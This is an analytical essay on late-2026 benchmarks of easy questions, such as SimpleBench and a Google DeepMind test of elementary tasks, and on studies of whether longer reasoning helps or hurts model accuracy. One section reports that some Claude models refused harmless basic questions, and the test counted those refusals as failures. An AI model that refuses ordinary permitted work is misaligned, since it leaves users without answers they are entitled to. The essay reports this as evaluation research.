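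Tang designed the questions for an average adult to answer within seconds but did not test any people, and some of the official answers are disputable. In one question, someone whose internet connection is down must choose between googling the problem and calling the provider. The expected answer is to call, because googling requires a connection, but many people would use their phone's mobile data. In another, a boat needs repair at a dock 100 metres along the shore. The expected answer is to sail there, but whether that is wise depends on what is wrong with the boat. Every model got the same three of the 100 questions wrong on every attempt, which may be because the models share a weakness or because the answer key is wrong. A language model also marked the responses, although Tang checked its marking against that of humans.

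### Have models passed the human baseline on SimpleBench?

SimpleBench, a set of trick questions and questions about space, time and social situations, has been running long enough to show how models have changed. According to the *SimpleBench* page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the benchmark has 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each, so guessing would score about 17%. Each model answers every question five times, and its score is its average accuracy. The standard prompt tells models to pick the most realistic answer and to think step by step. OpenAI's o-series models get the same prompt without the instruction to think step by step.

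These are some of the scores, alongside the human average of 83.7%:

| Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 17.8 |
| o1-preview | 41.7 |
| o3 (high) | 53.1 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 56.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 81.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 83.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 86.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6 |

The first five come from the SimpleBench leaderboard as of November 2025, when people still scored more than seven points higher than the best model. According to a newsletter by Doroshenko, Claude Fable 5 then took the lead from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 79.6%. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) records that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had passed the human average by September 8, 2026.

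The early scores show no consistent advantage for reasoning models. o1-preview did far better than GPT-4o, which was barely above guessing. But o3-mini at high effort scored 22.8%, below the 34.5% of GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained only 1.5 points from thinking, or about three questions, while Kimi K2 Thinking scored 13.3 points higher than Kimi K2. These differences probably understate the effect of reasoning, because the standard prompt made the non-reasoning models write out their steps too.

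The human average of 83.7% comes from nine native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, who each answered 25 questions. If those 225 answers were independent, the standard error would be about 2.5 points, so the average for people like them could plausibly lie between 79% and 89%. Claude Fable 5.1's score, 2.9 points above the human average, is well within that range. The best of the nine people scored 95.4%, as Tabbit also notes, which is well above any model on the September leaderboard.

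The 225 human answers are spread over 213 questions, or about one person per question, which is too few to tell which questions people find hard. We therefore can't tell whether the leading models miss the same questions as people do. If they do, the remaining errors might come from hard or ambiguous wording rather than from easy questions that still mislead models.

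## How often do the best models of late 2026 fail easy questions?

Humanity's First Exam, which Google DeepMind released on November 24, 2026, has a better human check than SimpleBench. Each model answered every question six times, and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of its attempts. The researchers kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong, so Astra's failure rate of about one in 45 doesn't necessarily apply to everyday questions.

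### How the researchers chose the questions

Kelly and colleagues started from social media posts that showed chatbots making elementary mistakes. They grouped the mistakes under 23 narrow skills, such as counting objects, naming colours and reversing text, and wrote new questions for each skill. A question had to be easy to explain and easy to solve without special knowledge, and a leading model's failure on it had to look absurd. At least one of five models available in spring 2026 also had to get the question wrong at least once in four attempts. They ended up with 321 "seed" questions.

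They then wrote four variants of each seed and kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it. They couldn't find four such variants for six of the seeds, which left 315 families of five questions.

Four people who had not worked on a seed then tried to answer it. They could use pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, but no calculator, web search or character counter. The models had no tools either. The researchers dropped 64 families because fewer than three of the four people answered the seed correctly. They dropped another 115 after a review found problems such as ambiguous wording, a wrong official answer or a variant that changed the task. Nearly half of the families that passed the human test failed this review, which suggests how hard it is to write a question that is both easy and clear. Finally, the researchers removed one variant from each remaining family, either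 one with a flaw or the one that models found easiest. The final set has 136 families of four, or 544 questions, 316 of which include an image.

On the 136 remaining seeds, people were right 90.8% of the time, and on the visual and spatial ones they typically took about a minute. The 90.8% is probably a little high, because the researchers used the same four answers per seed to select the seeds and to calculate the score. A seed was kept only if at least three of the four people got it right, so the score could not have been below 75%. Nobody tested people on the variants.

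The questions within a family can differ quite a lot. In one family, the seed asks for the colour of the second letter of every word in a picture. The variants ask about the third letter of each word in a neon sign, every vowel in a phrase, and the second consonant of each word on a whiteboard. A model that fails only the consonant question has not necessarily given inconsistent answers to the same problem.

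### From one attempt to 16

If a model answers a question correctly on c of its six attempts, its pass@1 for that question is c/6. Its pass^4 is the probability that four attempts picked at random from the six are all correct:

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the denominator is 15. On a question, a model scores 1 for six correct attempts, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four, and 0 for three or fewer. Family pass^4 is the product of the pass^4 scores of the four questions in a family, so a model that makes one mistake in its 24 attempts at a family scores 1/3.

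GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@1 was 97.8%. If each attempt had an independent 97.8% chance of being right, the probability of 16 correct attempts would be

0.978^16 ≈ 0.70

The measured family pass^4 was 92.4%, much higher than it would be if errors were independent, because Astra's errors cluster on a few questions. If a model always fails a certain question, asking it again doesn't lower the score further, and the model is more reliable on the other questions than its average suggests. Astra's pass^4 on single questions was 97.5%, barely below its pass@1 of 97.8%, so repeating a question lowers the score very little. Four questions at 97.5% each give 0.975^4 ≈ 0.90, close to the measured figure, so most of the drop from 97.8% to 92.4% comes from having to answer four different questions correctly.

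Kelly and colleagues also report "family pass@4", the probability that at least one of the 16 attempts at a family's four questions succeeds. The top 11 models all scored 100%, from which they conclude that when leading models fail these tasks, it is rarely because they lack the ability. That conclusion is too generous, since a model that can solve only one of the four questions still gets full credit for the family.

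### Scores of 18 models

The table shows all 18 models at their highest tested reasoning effort. The last three columns give family pass^4 in percent, for all 136 families and then for the two largest categories. "Math & Algorithmic" includes arithmetic, sorting, text editing and following strict instructions. "Vision" includes counting objects, naming colours, following arrows, and reading text and charts.

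| Model | pass@1 | All families | Math & Algorithmic | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 98.3 | 90.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 | 96.0 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 | 97.5 | 77.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 | 92.5 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 | 97.5 | 69.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.1 | 79.1 | 93.3 | 67.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.1 | 76.6 | 87.0 | 66.7 |
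| GPT-6.1 Terra | 94.7 | 76.4 | 86.6 | 71.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 | 83.3 | 62.4 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 92.5 | 68.9 | 93.3 | 47.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.7 | 67.6 | 85.3 | 55.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 | 75.2 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.1 | 56.8 | 76.8 | 42.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7 | 49.7 | 70.8 | 30.5 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83.8 | 44.7 | 69.6 | 29.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6 | 41.6 | 70.3 | 26.1 |
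| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8 | 25.6 | 30.0 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 18.6 | 46.5 | 4.1 |

The family scores have margins of error of four to eight points, so the order of neighbouring models means little, but the overall spread is much larger. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts but 29.4 points behind on families.

Twelve of the 18 models scored above the human score of 90.8% on single attempts. By this measure, the best models of late 2026 fail these easy questions less often than people do, even though the questions were hard for earlier models and were selected in a way that favoured people. There are no human family scores to compare, because nobody asked people to answer four versions of a question four times each. A person with an independent 90.8% chance of being right on each of 16 attempts would get all of them right only about 21% of the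 time, although human errors are unlikely to be independent either.

Models have improved quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol had a family pass^4 of 54.2%, compared with 86.9% for the newer GPT-6.2 Sol. Claude Opus 5 scored 47.3%, compared with 63.0% for Claude Opus 5.5. Neither older model was among the seven used to select questions, though both are related to models that were. GPT-5.5 scored 51.7%, but comparisons with it are less fair, since the researchers kept some questions because it had failed them.

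### Questions a model always fails and questions it sometimes fails

A model that is right on five attempts out of six can solve the question but doesn't do so reliably. If it is wrong all six times, it probably can't solve the question as asked. Users can catch an occasional error by asking several times and taking the most common answer, but this doesn't help if the model is wrong every time.

GPT-6.2 Astra gave 73 wrong answers in 3,264 attempts. Its published scores imply that about 66 of these came from about 11 questions that it failed on all six attempts. GPT-6 Luna was much less consistent. It had an 85.4% chance of solving a question at least once in four attempts, but only a 60.9% chance of solving it all four times. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from questions a model always fails and half from questions it sometimes fails.

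Failing one question in a family only weakly predicts failing the others. Among the top 12 models, in 61% to 85% of the families where a model failed at all, it failed only one question and solved the other three on every attempt. Different models tend to fail the same question. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, with 78 failures in 108 attempts, compared with 11 failures on the other three questions combined.

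If nearly every model misses the same variant, the official answer may be wrong. The researchers had manually reviewed this family and found it clear. They also had Claude Fable 5.2 check the failures of all 18 models, and it flagged only 3% of the wrong answers as possibly correct or defensible. That figure is an average, and the share could be higher for Astra, the best model. About 11 questions account for most of Astra's errors, so three or four faulty answer keys would explain roughly a third of them.

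### Errors in reading pictures

Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 classify the cause of one failed response for each of the 1,492 question-model pairs that produced a wrong answer. It attributed 73% of the wrong answers to errors of visual perception. The largest groups were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). A second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, put the visual share at 72% and chose the same cause as Claude in 84% of cases. People spot-checked the labels but did not validate them systematically.

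The 73% applies to this set of questions, 58% of which include an image, and to all 18 models together. The two lowest-ranked models gave about a third of the wrong answers. The gap between families with and without images was 8.0 points for GPT-6.2 Astra, the smallest of any model, and 46.4 points for Claude Fable 5.1.

In 40% of the failed combinations, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, although the second judge put the figure at 32%. Of 303 counting errors, 173 were near misses of this kind. Partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched together on a ring, contributed to 16% of the failed combinations.

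Models still sometimes answer the familiar version of a question, for example by giving the textbook answer to an altered riddle, or accept a false premise. These mistakes made up 8% of the wrong answers here, and the share would be larger in a set with more riddles. The smallest models made 111 of the 132 slips in simple text procedures. In 42 of these slips, the model worked out the right result step by step and then wrote down a different one.

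Pictures probably remain difficult partly because of how models take them in. A person counting mugs keeps looking back at the picture, while a typical model's software converts it once into a fixed sequence of tokens, from which the model then reasons. *BabyVision* (2026), a study of visual tasks that young children can do, suggests that models lose fine detail, such as the exact curve of an edge, when they compress shapes into something close to a verbal description. For example, "a piece with a wavy left side" may describe several jigsaw pieces that a person could tell apart by comparing their shapes directly. This explanation comes from studying examples of failure, not from an experiment that changed how a model takes in pictures.

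Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, tested tasks that are hard to solve from a single description. In one, you follow a tangled rope from its marked end and list the labelled points along the way. In another, you count the separate patches of grassland in an aerial view. A program generated the layout and the correct answer for each item, and an image model turned the layout into a realistic picture. There were 17 tasks with five pictures each:

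| | Correct out of 85 (%) |
|---|---|
| Three people, average | 96.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 |

GPT-5.5 scored zero on 11 of the 17 tasks. Zhang and colleagues describe typical failures such as stopping after counting five or six of ten items, or guessing where a path ends without following it. Coding agents that could write and run image-processing programs did better, but solved only 24.7% to 50.6%. They often didn't notice when their code had misread the picture.

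These results are strong evidence of a real visual weakness, because the researchers did not pick pictures that models had already failed. The high human score also shows that the image model did not make many of the answers wrong. But the researchers designed the tasks to require repeated looking, and following a rope through every crossing takes more effort than counting four mugs. GPT-5.5 got 84.5% of single attempts right on Humanity's First Exam, so the two tests clearly differ in difficulty. The study appeared in July 2026, before GPT-6.2 Astra was released.

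*Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar gap between text and pictures. Its questions came from students on a graduate AI course, who had to find problems that looked easy to people but that leading chatbots failed in October 2025. GPT-5.5 answered about 84% of the text questions correctly but only 59% of those with an image. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 83% and 67%. No model scored above 60% on counting objects in images. Only about 43 questions had an image and a text answer, so the exact figures are uncertain.

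### What the scores imply for everyday questions

Choosing questions that models have failed lowers their scores, as with the altered puzzles of Malek and colleagues. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge whose name Google's test plays on, also excluded every question that leading models could answer. *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (University of Sydney, 2026) gives this as the reason GPT-4o scored only 2.7% on the exam when chatbots were scoring above 90% on popular tests.

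Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their questions are meant to expose blind spots and are not a uniform sample of everyday queries. They add that 16 of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, and that these models did about as well on the seeds as on the variants. The newer models' mistakes therefore did not determine which questions went into the first drafts. But new models often share weaknesses with their predecessors, and the researchers later used answers from some of the tested models in the review and in deciding which variant to drop.

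To turn the scores into an everyday failure rate, we would need to know how many easy questions the researchers rejected because every model solved them. They give only the number they kept. If they rejected 20 questions for each one they kept, and Astra would get all the rejected ones right, its error rate would be about 0.1% on all the questions they tried, compared with 2.2% on the ones they kept.

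Errors on ordinary school mathematics are about that rare. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 versions of each of a set of simple word problems by changing the names and numbers. One problem asks for the combined length of the remoras attached to a fish, as a percentage of the fish's length. The small reasoning model gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.025% of versions of this problem, or about one in 4,000, even at low reasoning effort. The researchers took the most common answer from 16 attempts, which removes occasional slips, so the failure rate on a single attempt would be higher. They also cite earlier work that found a failure rate of about 0.1% for o1 on a standard set of such problems, after correcting errors in the answer key.

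Here too, the failures clustered on a few inputs. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. In one response, the model correctly worked out that 84 of the balls were golf balls, then gave two-sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. So a model can be extremely reliable on a type of question and still repeatedly fail particular instances of it. But developers train models heavily on school arithmetic, and no comparable failure rate is available for ordinary questions about pictures.

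Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can fail most multi-step tasks as small errors accumulate. If errors are independent, failure becomes more likely than success at 17 steps with 96% accuracy and at 35 steps with 98%. The warning is sound for long tasks in general, but these accuracy figures exaggerate the risk in ordinary work because they come from questions chosen because models fail them, and because errors cluster.

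Google is running a public competition until December 15, 2026 to find more everyday questions that current models get wrong. If the next version of the test uses them, lower scores would not show that models had become worse.

### Refusals and Google's role

A model also fails an attempt if it refuses to answer or runs out of tokens before it finishes. Wrong answers made up 95% of all failures, refusals 3% and unfinished answers 2%. Only Anthropic's models refused. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6% of attempts, which lowered its family pass^4 by 4.4 points, since one refusal can make a whole family count as failed.

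Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures because a model should not refuse harmless, basic tasks. That makes sense for someone who needs an answer, but a refusal doesn't show that the model can't count or read, so they also report scores that count every refusal, unfinished answer and technical fault as correct. Claude Fable 5.2's score rises from 73.7% to 76.9%, and only three pairs of neighbours in the ranking swap places. They say refusals largely explain why Claude Opus 5.5 trails the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5, but Opus is still 2.6 points behind on the adjusted scores, down from 4.6.

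A more serious concern is that Google made the test and sells seven of the models in the table, all named Gemini. Gemini also generated most of the images, and Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the answers. The researchers reply that OpenAI's models lead on questions with images and that people did best on the visual seeds, so the generated images don't seem to favour Google's models or confuse people. They concede that using one company's model to mark the answers could introduce a subtle bias.

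Claude checked only the answers that Gemini had marked wrong, so it could not find wrong answers that Gemini had marked right. Santelmo and colleagues looked for such errors in a related model, Gemini 3 Flash, by comparing its marks with human ones. Gemini 3 Flash was more likely to accept a wrong answer from another company's model than from one of Google's, so these errors did not favor Google's models.

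The choice of models used to select questions may explain part of OpenAI's lead, though the researchers don't discuss this. Three of the seven models were Google's, three were Anthropic's and one, GPT-5.5, was OpenAI's. A question that only Google's or Anthropic's models tend to fail therefore had more chances to get into the test than one that only OpenAI's models tend to fail. Outsiders can inspect only 112 of the 544 questions, because Google keeps the rest private so that developers can't train on them.

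## Does longer thinking help or hurt on easy questions?

The effect of longer thinking on easy questions varies. Kelly and colleagues ranked their 18 models by scores at the highest reasoning effort, but also ran each one at low effort. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra's family pass^4 was 18 points lower, while Gemini 4 Neon's was a point higher, even though Neon wrote less than a tenth as many thinking tokens. In Gema and colleagues' two-object test, several models got worse as they thought for longer. Researchers also mean different things when they report that a model thinks too much.

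### Three claims about long reasoning

The strongest claim is that a model would do better without thinking at all. A more moderate claim is that some thinking helps, but accuracy falls beyond a certain point. The weakest is that wrong answers tend to be long, which doesn't show whether the length caused the errors.

There is good evidence that wrong answers tend to be long. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a study in which wrong answers on hard benchmarks, including the AIME, used 225% more tokens than right ones. The study attributed the errors to models switching between approaches and giving up on each too early, rather than to too much thinking.

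A made-up example shows how length and error can go together when length does nothing. Suppose a model goes off course in one attempt out of five. These attempts are long, and half of them end in a wrong answer, whether or not anybody cuts them short. All the other attempts are short and right. Now take five attempts at each question and rank them by length, as Gema and colleagues did when the models chose how long to think. The shortest attempt is off course only if all five are, which almost never happens, so the shortest attempts are right nearly every time. The longest is off course if at least one of the five is, which has a probability of

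1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67

so the longest attempts are right only about 66% of the time. Accuracy falls by a third as length increases, although length has no effect at all.

To test whether length matters, an experimenter has to control it by switching thinking off, changing the effort setting, or stopping the trace at a chosen point. But a model forced to use a large budget may treat an easy question as a hard one, and a model stopped halfway may not have an answer yet. Comparing two separate models gives weaker evidence than varying the length within one model.

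Repeated attempts are also needed to tell whether more effort hurts, because a model can fail a task by chance. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) tested eight models on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for AI agents. At its highest effort, each model failed some tasks that it had solved at its lowest. But if a model has an 80% chance of solving a task at either setting, it will solve it at low effort and fail it at high effort 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2). The paper therefore doesn't treat these failures as proof that the models got worse at those tasks.

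### Easy puzzles

The best-known evidence that thinking can hurt comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, June 2025). The researchers used four puzzles that they could make larger step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, you move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^n − 1 moves with n discs, so three discs need seven moves and eight need 255. The study compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3, using 25 attempts at each puzzle size.

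On the smallest puzzles, the models without thinking did about as well as the models with thinking, or better, and used fewer tokens. Thinking helped on medium-sized puzzles, but every model scored close to zero on the largest ones.

The researchers write in their summary that non-reasoning models "outperform" reasoning models on easy puzzles, but in their results section they more cautiously describe the performance as "comparable to, or even better". One of their comparisons also favours short answers. It allows both versions the same total number of tokens and counts a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeds, so a model that answers briefly gets more attempts. This measures how efficiently a model uses tokens, not whether thinking makes its answers worse.

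Shojaee and colleagues then used a simulator to check every candidate solution in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces. On easy puzzles, the model often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, later candidates tended to be less accurate than earlier ones with one to four discs, but slightly more accurate with five to seven. The pattern on easy puzzles is good evidence of wasted effort, but a wrong candidate late in a trace doesn't mean the final answer was wrong. The researchers also recorded only "unique" solutions. If a repeated solution counted once, a model that found the answer early and later returned to it would seem to have produced mostly wrong candidates after finding it.

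### Simple instructions

*When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on instructions that are easy to understand and that a program can check, such as writing at least 400 words or using no commas. Most models complied less often when told to reason step by step first. Llama 3 8B's compliance rate fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. The paper's text reports a drop for 13 of 14 models, but its table lists only 13 models, 12 of which dropped.

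The reasoning often focused on content and neglected a simple limit, or it led the model to add a helpful comment that broke a rule. It did help the model meet some exact requirements, such as using the letter q six times.

Most of these were non-reasoning models prompted to reason. The effect nearly disappeared in models trained to reason. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% with thinking off and 90.2% with it on, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 85.2% and DeepSeek-R1 83.3%. With 541 prompts, differences this small could be due to chance, so the study provides little evidence that reasoning models are worse at following simple instructions.

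### Questions with a missing fact

Some questions need no calculation because they have no answer. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, gave models several kinds. For the easiest, they swapped the questions of school mathematics problems, so that a story about Paco's cookies might end by asking how many pencils "she" has. For a harder set of 582, they removed one necessary number from a word problem. They measured the length of each answer and how often the model pointed out the gap instead of giving a number. These are results for the harder set:

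| Model | Tokens, complete question | Tokens, number missing | Pointed out the gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 246 | 219 | 44.0 |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7 |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5 |

The non-reasoning models (top three rows) wrote slightly less when a number was missing. The reasoning models wrote two to four times as much, and most of them pointed out the gap less often than the non-reasoning models did. However, o1 pointed it out more often than any other model in the study, so reasoning training doesn't have to cause this weakness. Even the non-reasoning models missed about half of the gaps.

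In 95.5% of DeepSeek-R1's traces, some step raised the possibility that the question had no solution, on average at about the second step out of 54. The model then continued, guessing at what the user meant and rereading the question. When asked only "What is the value of a?", it wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2.

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared models with people. They recruited 126 people and analysed the answers of the 83 who passed an attention check. Each person labelled six questions as answerable or not. People recognised unanswerable questions well above chance, though in mathematics they recognised answerable ones more reliably. They spent about the same time on both kinds. All the reasoning models, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters, were worse at recognising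 unanswerable questions than both people and the non-reasoning versions of the same models.

People had some help, since they saw examples first and then chose between two labels. The models had to write their own answers, but their prompt included a warning that information might be missing. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that reasoning training caused the gap between the two versions of each model. This is plausible, but the two versions may also differ in other parts of their training.

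Unlike those two studies, *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) controlled the length of thinking, assigning models one of five amounts of reasoning. Models recognised that a question had no determinate answer 77.1% of the time when they answered directly, 66.5% with the shortest reasoning and 62.1% with the longest. On control questions that did have an answer, accuracy stayed near 82% throughout. The models that answered directly were therefore not just calling more questions unanswerable, because that would have lowered their accuracy on the controls.

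About 11 of the 15 points were lost between no reasoning and the shortest reasoning, so most of the harm on such questions came from reasoning at all rather than from reasoning for longer.

### Stopping a trace early

Jang and colleagues ran a more direct test of length, using the altered competition mathematics problems described earlier. One of these states that z is a positive real number, but models treated it as a complex number, as in the original. The researchers let Qwen3-32B think up to a fixed number of tokens. They then added a sentence saying that time was limited and made the model answer at once. These are the percentages of correct answers:

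| Limit on thinking (tokens) | Altered AIME problems | Original AIME problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 51.5 | 28.7 |
| 6,000 | 39.7 | 50.0 |
| 10,000 | 36.0 | 57.4 |
| No added limit | 29.6 | 72.8 |

The same change in length had opposite effects on the two sets. There were only 34 altered problems, but the 22-point difference between the first and last rows is well beyond the margins of error of about seven points. Because the experimenters chose where to stop the traces, this is evidence that the later parts turned right answers into wrong ones.

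The evidence is less clear on whether a little thinking is better than none. The model solved 43.4% of the altered AIME problems with thinking off, and more with 2,000 tokens of thinking. On a second altered set, from the MATH500 benchmark, it solved 47.1% with thinking off and 42.0% with 2,000 tokens. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. These problems are also far from trivial for most adults, although the altered condition often makes the solution shorter.

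In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) stopped a model's reasoning traces after every step and made it answer. They call overthinking "harmful" if the model would have been right at some earlier step but ends up wrong. On AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, this happened in 7.1% of the traces of VL-Rethinker, an open reasoning model. Yet the model scored 83.6% with its full reasoning and 82.4% with none, so thinking must have corrected at least as many answers as it spoiled.

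The researchers also report that stopping at the first correct step would raise accuracy by up to 23 points, but doing so requires knowing the right answer. The gain also equals the rate of harmful overthinking by definition, so it isn't separate evidence. Some of these early "correct" answers may be luck. A model that guesses independently among four options at five points in a trace has a 76% chance of being right at least once (1 − 0.75^5). Caldarella and colleagues reply that harmful overthinking was more common on open-ended questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%). That counts against pure guessing, although the open-ended questions may also have been harder.

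The researchers stopped each trace once its answer had stayed the same for five steps, a rule that can be applied without knowing the right answer. Compared with full reasoning, this cut the average length by about half and lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. They also report that it raised the rate of harmful overthinking from 10.1% to 18.4%, but those figures don't fit their definition. Adding them to the accuracy scores implies that 82.7% of the shortened traces contained a right answer at some point, compared with 76.6% of the full ones, even though a shortened trace can't contain a right answer that the full one lacks.

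*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) reduces the role of luck by sampling several answers at each point in the trace. Across six models, accuracy at the end of the trace was 5.6 to 13.4 points below its peak. This gap is probably still an overestimate, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. Most later steps made no difference, but the rest lowered accuracy more often than they raised it.

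### Where thinking helps

The strongest evidence that thinking helps on easy questions comes from Kelly and colleagues, who changed only the effort setting. Gemini 3.6 Flash had a family pass^4 of 8.0% with no thinking, 36.6% at low effort, and 44.7% at high effort, so low effort accounted for 78% of the gain. Family pass^4 magnifies differences, but the pattern also holds on single attempts, where low effort accounted for 91% of the gain. The smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite needed more thinking. Its family pass^4 rose from 0.9% with no thinking to 8.6% at low effort and 18.6% at high effort.

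The next table compares six of the newer models at low effort and at the highest setting. The scores are family pass^4 in percent.

| Model | Average thinking tokens | All families | Math & Algorithmic | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 14 → 204 | 74.3 → 92.4 | 57.2 → 98.3 | 83.7 → 90.2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 29 → 6,616 | 63.1 → 80.5 | 55.1 → 97.5 | 66.8 → 69.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 32 → 6,340 | 35.3 → 67.6 | 43.9 → 85.3 | 35.9 → 55.7 |
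| Claude Opus 5.5 | 252 → 5,162 | 61.1 → 63.0 | 72.8 → 75.2 | 51.9 → 51.5 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 601 → 13,775 | 70.2 → 68.9 | 85.5 → 93.3 | 62.1 → 47.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 787 → 9,852 | 86.8 → 85.8 | 95.8 → 97.5 | 81.8 → 77.3 |

Kelly and colleagues note that sensitivity to effort varies widely, even between similar models. This is probably partly because models do different amounts of thinking at "low" effort. The three models that gained most in the table averaged fewer than 35 thinking tokens at low effort, while the three whose scores stayed flat averaged hundreds. This can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote 752 tokens at low effort and still gained 30.7 points at its highest setting.

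All 18 models did better on mathematical and symbolic tasks at the highest setting, but eight did worse on vision. The average gain was 28.5 points on questions about following strict constraints but only 1.9 points on counting objects in pictures. Hydrogen had the largest drop on vision, at 14 points, but there are only 51 vision families, and the margins of error on its two scores overlap.

These results make sense if thinking helps mainly when a question has steps to write out, as in reversing a word or sorting a list. If the model has misread a picture, writing more text doesn't help it see the picture better, and may give it more chances to make a mistake. In a trace from Caldarella and colleagues, a model correctly counted six missing bricks, then wrongly stated that two were missing on the right-hand side and changed its answer to five.

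*CaveBench* (2026), whose questions about physical experiments are not easy for people, found that higher effort can help or hurt. The share of six-part questions answered entirely correctly rose from 59.5% to 74.0% for OpenAI's Sol but fell from 15.5% to 8.0% for Gemini. The researchers suggest that extra effort may lead a model to consider more details of the image without ensuring that it reads them correctly.

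Thinking can also hurt on text. *SLMJury* (2026) had small models judge whether another model's answers were right. Qwen2.5-3B correctly judged 96.0% of answers to one set of school mathematics problems with a budget of ten tokens, but 85.5% with 8,192. In the longer version, it followed the other model's mistaken steps and accepted the result. But on questions about what a pronoun refers to, which people usually answer at a glance, longer reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6%. We therefore can't tell whether a model needs to think about a question from how easy it is for people. Tang's BrainBench comparison, discussed earlier, was too small to show whether longer thinking helps or hurts on trick questions.

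### How training might cause overthinking

The usual explanation starts with rewards that ignore length, like DeepSeek's. With such rewards, another check costs nothing and might catch a mistake.

Easy questions could teach a model to be brief, but they have little influence on this kind of training. As explained earlier, a model learns nothing from a question when all 16 of its attempts are right. A model that is right 99% of the time gets all 16 right in about 85% of cases (0.99^16). Developers therefore often remove such questions before training to save computation. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

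Unanswerable questions are a separate issue. If every training question has an answer, "I don't know" never earns a reward, while a guess sometimes does. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) proposes adding unanswerable problems and giving the full reward on them only when the model declines to answer.

Researchers have tested parts of this explanation. *Shorter but not Worse* (2025) trained a model on a set with a high proportion of moderately easy problems, which developers often discard, and the model learned to reason more briefly. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) compared patterns of activity inside a model before and after training. Training on hard problems strengthened patterns linked to connecting words such as "therefore" and "so", while training on problems the model already solved strengthened patterns linked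 to reducing a calculation to its result. This finding fits the explanation, but the link between those patterns and longer answers is an interpretation.

Models can lose accuracy as well as brevity. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) found that models trained on hard problems gradually lost the ability to solve easier ones, although they also learned to solve problems they previously couldn't. The easier problems came from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics questions, so the finding may not extend to trivial tasks such as counting mugs.

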